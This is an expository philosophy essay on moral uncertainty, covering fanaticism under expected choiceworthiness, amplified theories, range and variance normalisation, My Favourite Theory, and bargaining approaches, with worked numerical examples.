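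Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the usual methods favour the smaller versions. When the grounds are the same, a theory and its amplified versions give the same verdicts and explanations. The larger versions are also just as simple and general, since they postulate nothing extra. They would fit our background knowledge less well only if it included the claim that moral stakes are never so high, which Baker thinks would be ad hoc. That leaves raw intuition, which can't rule out every version with stakes large enough to dominate. For example, if morality is about acting in ways we can justify to each person, perhaps doing so is just incredibly important.

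Baker's other argument draws on Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge. If a hall contains exactly fifty people and you judge at a glance that it has at least fifty, your judgement is correct but isn't knowledge, because you could easily have made it with only forty-nine people there. Baker applies this to the version of T with the smallest k that makes it fanatical. Someone who judges this version false because it is fanatical could easily have judged the same of a version with k smaller by 0.0000001, which isn't fanatical. Baker says this second judgement would be mistaken, so the first isn't knowledge.

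That doesn't quite follow. A version of T can be false without being fanatical, and at most one version is true, so almost any judgement that a particular version is false will be correct. The argument works better against a claim to know that a version is fanatical, and it applies only near the boundary. It gives no reason to doubt that we can know versions far beyond the boundary to be false, and if we could exclude all of those, the average of k would be finite.

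Baker is arguing here against knowledge-first decision theory, which lets people ignore possibilities they know to be false even if they have some credence in them. Under MEC, high-stakes versions of a theory won't dominate if credence in them is low enough and falls fast enough as the stakes rise. This doesn't require knowing that those versions are false, just as you can be nearly certain that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing that it will.

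But if the evidence can't distinguish between the versions, it's unclear why credence should fall fast enough. The shares have to approach zero because they add up to 1, but shares that halve do this too and still give an infinite average. The same lack of evidence makes it harder to justify spreading credence differently over T's versions than over R's. If the two spreads match and have finite averages, the multipliers cancel, provided we can say what counts as a match between T and R.

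### Whether decision theory can solve the problem

A theory can have much more at stake than its rivals without being amplified. MacAskill and colleagues compare total utilitarianism, which counts everyone who will ever live, with a version that counts only people who already exist. Even if both give a present person the same value, total utilitarianism has far more at stake in most decisions that affect the long-term future. They estimate that about 7 billion people exist now, while the expected number of future people is at least in the tens of trillions. Even a small credence in total utilitarianism could therefore outweigh the other view.

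If high-stakes versions of a theory dominate the decision even when they are very improbable, MacAskill and colleagues don't think this counts against the comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but it would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet wouldn't be so bad. Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes are a problem for decision theory in general, and MacAskill and colleagues expect that whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too.

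Baker is sceptical and goes through the main candidates. In one example, a person has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. The first option scores 10 on the moderate theory and 5 on the fanatical theory, while the second scores 5 and 1,000,000. Their expected scores are about 10 and 15, so MEC recommends the second option, even though it is almost certainly worse.

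One proposal is to put an upper limit on value. But the limit would have to apply to every theory the person takes seriously, and total utilitarianism has none, since each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. Adding a new theory with a limit wouldn't help unless her credence in theories without one fell to zero.

A person could instead leave the theories' numbers alone and be averse to risk. Baker's illustration replaces each score x with 100 × tanh(x/100), a function that is close to x for small values and levels off at 100. The moderate option then wins by about 9.97 to 5. But this also hides differences that should matter. If one theory with 49% credence favours an option by 100,000, and another with 51% favours the alternative by 10,000, both scores become almost exactly 100 and the alternative wins because it has more credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy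 describes a related problem with limiting the value of saving lives. For some number n, a given chance of saving n lives would be better than a chance 1% smaller, in relative terms, of saving any finite number of lives, however large.

According to Baker, Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which gives less weight to small probabilities, doesn't avoid the problem either. Large enough stakes still dominate unless the weight falls to zero, and ignoring small probabilities has serious problems of its own.

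Someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should presumably also be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate. As the fanatical theory's stakes rise, following it becomes ever more important under MEC, but hardly more important under the risk-averse rule. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that the fanatical view therefore dominates. If you are evenly divided over whether value has a limit, getting 10 billion units of value if it has no limit seems better than getting 50,000 if it does. And if value has no limit, a minuscule chance of infinite value beats 10 billion units, so that chance should also beat the 50,000.

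In a comment on the post, Michael O'Connor denies that value is a countable quantity that different views measure on the same scale. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument doesn't need a common unit, only that some outcomes are clearly better on one view than other outcomes are on another. But those are still intertheoretic comparisons, and the argument also assumes that stakes should count when we are unsure how to deal with risk. Baker describes how one could resist the argument by holding that people ought to follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure which one it is, and that the correct theory isn't fanatical. Someone who takes this externalist view of decision theory would need a reason not to be an externalist about morality as well.

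In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins attributes swamping to the way rules such as MEC assign values to options, which is to ask something like how much one desires an option on the supposition that a given theory is true. If this is right, changing the attitude to risk wouldn't correct the problem, because it comes from the values used in the calculation.

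### Doug's lie

MacAskill and colleagues also have a reply that depends on uncertainty about a theory's scale. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which saving the ten has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01. He has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely bad on the absolutist theory, he should not lie under MEC. But a real person would also have some credence in a theory that absolutely forbids letting the ten die, so both options would be infinitely bad in expectation and MEC couldn't compare them.

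Jacob Ross suggested that people should have at most an infinitesimal credence in absolutist theories. MacAskill and colleagues think that would be overconfident, given that Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists. They instead propose two ways to put utilitarianism on the same scale as absolutism. The theories could agree about how important it is to save a life, which makes lying infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. Or they could agree about how bad it is to lie, which makes saving a life infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. Doug should have some credence in both versions of utilitarianism.

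Each theory then gives lying a pair of numbers, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. Not lying scores zero on both under every theory.

| Theory | First number for lying | Second number for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, agreeing about lives | 0 | 9.9 |
| Utilitarianism, agreeing about lying | 99 | 0 |
| Absolutism | −1 | 10 |

MacAskill and colleagues say that Doug should lie if his credence in the version that agrees about lying is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This is correct for the numbers in the table. The expected first number for lying is 99 times his credence in that version, minus his credence in absolutism. If the ratio of the two credences is exactly one ninety-ninth, the expected first number is zero, and the second numbers break the tie in favour of lying. With 1% credence in absolutism, he should therefore lie if he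 has only about 0.01% credence in that version.

However, the table doesn't match the case as described. If saving ten lives has a value of 10 and the lie has a disvalue of 0.01, the net benefit is 9.99, which is 999 times the disvalue of the lie. The figures 9.9 and 99 would fit a lie with a disvalue of 0.1. With the original numbers, the threshold is one 999th, and Doug needs only about 0.001%, so the correction helps the argument.

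The version that agrees about lying is in effect infinitely amplified relative to the one that agrees about lives, so the proposal uses one fanatical theory to cancel another. MacAskill and colleagues admit that the version that agrees about lying seems less natural to them, and that two-part values may not fit their universal scale account. Finite amplification also changes the threshold. If Doug divides his credence in absolutism among versions with an average k of 100, the table's threshold rises from 1/99 to 100/99, so he needs slightly more credence in the less natural version of utilitarianism than in absolutism.

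Meanwhile, almost 99% of his credence is in utilitarianism as he would ordinarily understand it, and that theory only breaks ties. Baker complains that a similar rule, on which we should choose the option with the best chance of infinite value, would give advice for the wrong reason even if the advice were reasonable.

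## Equalising the influence of theories, or doing without a common unit

MEC gives a theory with large numbers more influence because it uses the numbers without rescaling them. Someone who objects to this can rescale every theory's numbers before adding them up, or choose a rule that never compares one theory's numbers with another's. Either approach can stop a theory with doubled numbers from outweighing its rivals, but neither by itself settles whether that theory really assigns higher stakes than the original.

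### Rescaling by range or by variance

Ted Lockhart proposed the simplest kind of rescaling, range normalisation, in 2000. It treats the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. If three options score 0, 2 and 4 on T, they score 0, 4 and 8 on T doubled, and both sets of scores become 0, 0.5 and 1.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) instead defend variance normalisation, which uses every score, including those in the middle. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

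| Step | T | T doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 4, 8 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 |
| Squared distances from the mean | 4, 0, 4 | 16, 0, 16 |
| Variance | 2.67 | 10.67 |
| Standard deviation | 1.63 | 3.27 |
| Scores divided by standard deviation | 0, 1.22, 2.45 | 0, 1.22, 2.45 |

Multiplying every score by k also multiplies the range and the standard deviation by k, so the division removes k. Abram Demski's essay *Comparing Utilities* describes the method as dividing by the variance rather than the standard deviation, but that would not remove k, because variance grows with the square of k. T's scores would become 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and those of T doubled would become 0, 0.375 and 0.75, so doubling a theory would halve its influence.

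### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these methods by the principle of equal say, under which theories held with equal credence should have equal influence on the decision. Range normalisation does badly on this test because it ignores everything between the extremes. With ten options, for example, an absolutist theory might give 1 to the five that break no rule and 0 to the five that do, while a second theory gives 0 to one option, 1 to another and 0.5 to the other eight. The ranges are equal, but most pairs of options differ by 1 on the absolutist theory and don't differ on the second. Equalising the variance makes the second theory's range about 2.2 times the absolutist's, which partly compensates for this difference.

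They also give a more vivid case, in which a woman can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Under range normalisation, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. So she mustn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

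Two formal arguments favour variance normalisation. The first treats each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. Theories on which all options are equally good lie along a line and have no influence on any decision, so a theory's distance from that line can measure its influence. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation. But if we measure distance by the largest difference on any single coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

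The second argument uses a notion of voting power: how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standards, for someone who doesn't yet know how the rest of her credence will be divided. Only variance normalisation makes this equal for all theories. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, we must instead normalise by the average absolute difference between pairs of options. Variance is the only measure that both arguments can support. MacAskill and colleagues credit the results to an earlier note by Owen Cotton-Barratt, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), which presents them as results about combining different people's preferences.

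Demski points out a further advantage of variance normalisation, which matters for voters but not for moral theories, since theories can't misreport anything. Under range normalisation, voters can gain influence by pretending to love or hate options they find middling, and variance normalisation penalises this.

### Three aims

Whether any of this counts against amplified theories depends on what the rescaling is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims without choosing one.

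The aim of normalisation might be to find out how theories really compare. If so, T and T doubled have the same stakes and differ only in notation. This is the only aim that rules out distinct amplified theories, and the argument against structural accounts is directed at it.

Equalising might instead limit the influence of high-stakes theories even though their stakes really are higher. A similar case among people is the "utility monster", someone whose preferences are so strong that they would settle every collective decision. We could accept that the preferences are that strong and still give them less weight. Likewise, someone could believe that twice as much is at stake on T doubled as on T and decide not to let that affect her choices.

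Equalising the influence of theories might instead supply a scale where none exists, so that a person with credence in incomparable theories can still make a reasonable choice. MacAskill and colleagues use it this way in their book. This use has no implications for T and T doubled, because one theory is an amplified version of another only if the two already share a scale.

An obvious objection to equal say is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on the first aim, but they think it clearly bears on the other two. That seems right for the third, because if there is no fact about which theory has the higher stakes, equalising the stakes doesn't misrepresent anything.

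### Normalising comparable theories as a group

MacAskill and colleagues have the third aim, so they don't normalise theories against each other if they are already comparable, because this would contradict the comparisons that hold between them. They put each set of comparable theories on its common scale, take the variance of all the scores on that scale, and set this equal to the variance of each theory outside the set.

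Suppose T and T doubled share a scale and some third theory can't be compared with either. T's scores are 0, 2 and 4, and T doubled's are 0, 4 and 8. Pooled, they have a standard deviation of about 2.77. Dividing by the standard deviation gives T scores of 0, 0.72 and 1.44, and T doubled scores of 0, 1.44 and 2.89, so the differences between T doubled's scores are still twice T's. If the third theory were also comparable with them, the scores wouldn't be normalised and T doubled would have its full effect.

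MacAskill and colleagues explain the pooling with a diagram and no formula, which leaves at least two things open. One is where to set each theory's zero point. They say they compare only differences in choiceworthiness across theories, not levels, but the pooled variance depends on levels. If T doubled's scores were 10, 14 and 18, the differences between options would stay the same, yet the pooled standard deviation would rise to 6.53 and both theories would lose more than half their influence against the outsider. Setting each theory's mean to zero before pooling would avoid this.

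The other is whether credence affects the pool. If it doesn't, then merely adding a version of T with 1,000 times the stakes, at a credence of one in a billion, would raise the standard deviation to more than 900 and leave T and T doubled with almost no influence on anything outside the group. Weighting each theory's scores by its credence prevents that. With means set to zero and weights in proportion to credence, the whole family's influence, compared with that of T alone at the same total credence, is

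(average of k) ÷ (square root of the average of k²)

This ratio is never more than 1. Splitting credence evenly between T and T doubled gives 1.5 ÷ 1.58, or about 0.95. So amplification counts in full inside the group, but spreading credence over amplified versions slightly weakens the family against an incomparable rival.

### What equal influence costs

MacAskill and colleagues give several cases against using normalisation to say how theories really compare. In one, two versions of utilitarianism differ only in whether animals count. The first counts only humans, while the second counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's.

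| Outcome | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, range normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The natural view is that the 100 humans are worth the same on both theories. Range normalisation makes them worth only a fifth as much on the theory that counts animals as on the theory that doesn't. Variance normalisation does little better, with a ratio of about 0.22. Under either method, someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that people matter much less than she had thought.

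Another case follows Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and gives up his values one by one. First he decides that art has no value in itself, then that other people give him no reasons to act, and finally that his own happiness doesn't matter. It is natural to say that he sees less and less value in the world. But if normalisation gives the true stakes, each loss makes his remaining values more important. Suppose his own happiness once accounted for a tenth of the gap between the best and worst options. Just before he stops valuing it, it accounts for the whole gap, and then the stakes drop to nothing in one step.

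These cases are no objection to someone who normalises for either of the other reasons, but Baker has a case that is. A person is evenly divided between Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the poor and Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches that life is short and complicated and that we should take it easy. Intuitively, she should put far more of her money and effort into helping others than into bowling and white Russians. But if we normalise the two outlooks, Dudeism has as much influence on what she should do as Singer's view.

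A defender of equal say can reply that the intuition already assumes the two outlooks are comparable. If they were incomparable, there would be no fact that more is at stake on Singer's view for normalisation to ignore. If they are comparable, MacAskill and colleagues would put them in one group, and Singer's view would keep its higher stakes. I think this reply works for the third aim. It doesn't help someone who admits that Singer's stakes are higher but normalises anyway to avoid fanaticism, because normalising reduces the influence of Singer's view at 50% credence as well as that of a wild theory at one in a million.

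### One decision or all of them

The rescaling so far has been narrow normalisation, which covers only the options in a single decision. Broad normalisation covers all the decisions a person might face, and it preserves something that narrow normalisation loses.

Suppose a utilitarian theory and a Kantian one disagree about whether to tell a lie and about how much to give to charity. On the utilitarian theory, the gap between the options is 1 for lying and 9 for giving. On the Kantian theory, it is 9 for lying and 1 for giving. Narrow range normalisation turns all four gaps into 1, so a person with equal credence in the theories faces a tie in both decisions. Broad range normalisation divides each theory's gaps by their average, which is 5 for both theories. The gaps for lying become 0.2 on the utilitarian theory and 1.8 on the Kantian one, and the gaps for giving become 1.8 and 0.2. She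 then follows the Kantian theory on lying and the utilitarian theory on giving.

Broad normalisation therefore lets some decisions matter more than others within a theory, but it still removes the effect of amplifying the whole theory. Doubling the utilitarian theory makes its gaps 2 and 18, with an average of 10, and dividing by that average gives 0.2 and 1.8 again. Baker describes normalisation as entirely insensitive to stakes. That is too strong for the broad version, but the Dudeism example still applies, because if Dudeism implies that everything matters only a little, broad normalisation scales all of it up.

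Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version and prove that every narrow method can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three theories have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ranks C above B above A, the second A above C above B, and the third B above A above C. When only two options are available, a narrow method gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option favoured by theories with more total credence wins. B beats A with 0.7 of the credence, C beats B with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.6.

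The book, which shares two authors with the paper, tentatively prefers the narrow version because people could use it. To apply the broad version, you would need to know roughly where an option falls among all the options you might ever face, and you would need a way to weight those possible decisions. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting them by the person's fundamental prior credences, the ones she would have before any evidence, so that the weights never change. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds it implausible that what a person should do now could depend on such priors.

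### Following one theory

Other rules need no common unit. The simplest, known as My Favourite Theory, is to follow one's most probable theory. It ignores stakes, but splitting a theory in two can change its advice, so it matters whether T and T doubled count as separate theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in T, 0.3 in T doubled and 0.4 in R. Under this rule, they should choose B, as R recommends, if T and T doubled are separate theories, and A if they are the same theory.

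The test that Gustafsson and Torpman devised for this rule treats them as one theory, so the answer is A, and it would still be A if the factor were a million. Whether an amplified theory is a different theory has a direct practical effect here, and that effect does not depend on how much is at stake.

Gustafsson used to defend My Favourite Theory and now rejects it, for a reason that also affects normalisation. Someone has half her credence in each of two theories and must choose between two options after a new argument raises one theory to 0.6, though she doesn't yet know which. Whichever theory gains support will value the first option at 5 and the second at 4, while the other will value them at 1 and 4. If she follows the better-supported theory, she will always take the first option. But if either theory is true, this plan has an expected value on that theory of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4,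 while always taking the second option has a value of 4, so the plan is worse by the standards of both theories.

Narrow range and variance normalisation lead to the same bad plan, because when there are only two options, both methods make the gap between them equal across theories. The objection doesn't depend on a common unit, since each calculation uses only one theory's values, and it would still hold if either theory's values were doubled. Rescaling over everything that was possible at the start avoids the bad plan, but Gustafsson objects that options the agent can no longer reach would then affect what she should do.

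### Bargaining

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) treat moral uncertainty as a negotiation. Each theory has an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals with each other. If there are no deals worth making, a donor with the credences above gives 60% of her money where T and T doubled recommend and 40% where R does. The split is the same whether we count T and T doubled as one theory or two.

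Deals become worthwhile when the theories' representatives would otherwise undo each other's work. In one example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If each representative spends half her money, the effects cancel and both gain nothing. Both think that malaria nets have some value, and funding only nets would be worth 3 to each. To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies the representatives' gains relative to having no deal and picks the deal with the largest product. Nets win with 3 × 3 = 9. Multiplying all of anti-natalism's numbers by ten raises the product for nets to 90, but it also multiplies every other deal's product by ten, so nets still win.

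The rule ignores the size of a theory's numbers, but the number of representatives can affect the result. Suppose a deal produces 6 units of benefit to divide between T's cause and R's, and T's cause gets x. With one representative each, the product of the gains is x × (6 − x), which is largest when x is 3. If T doubled also has its own representative, the product becomes x × 2x × (6 − x), which is largest when x is 4. This change is due entirely to the extra representative, since the factor of 2 has no effect. Raising each gain to the power of the person's credence in that theory would solve the problem, because splitting a theory into two versions would then divide its exponent between them.

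Baker's difficulty also arises for bargaining. Someone divided between Singer and Dudeism spends half her money on taking it easy, unless a deal between the two is possible.

### Expectations without comparisons between theories

Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) keeps the idea of an expectation, and Baker describes it as a variant of MEC that doesn't depend on intertheoretic comparisons. If a person can form expectations about an option's value without first giving numbers to whole theories, she doesn't have to choose a unit for T. Amplification could then affect her only by changing the value she expects particular options to have. This makes the puzzle less conspicuous, but someone who suspects that everything that matters according to T matters twice as much as she thought still has to decide how far to raise her expectations.

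Makins would take the numbers from the person's own desires. He replaces an option's choiceworthiness according to a theory, which MEC uses, with how much the person desires the option on the supposition that the theory is true. These desires all belong to one person, so they can share a scale even if the theories don't. T doubled has twice T's influence only if the person would care twice as much on supposing it true. Someone whose concern always matched the stakes would make the same choices as someone following MEC and be equally open to fanaticism, unlike someone whose concern levels off. But two people with identical moral beliefs could then have reason to act differently, and someone could give animal suffering little weight because she wouldn't much mind it, even on the supposition that it matters enormously.
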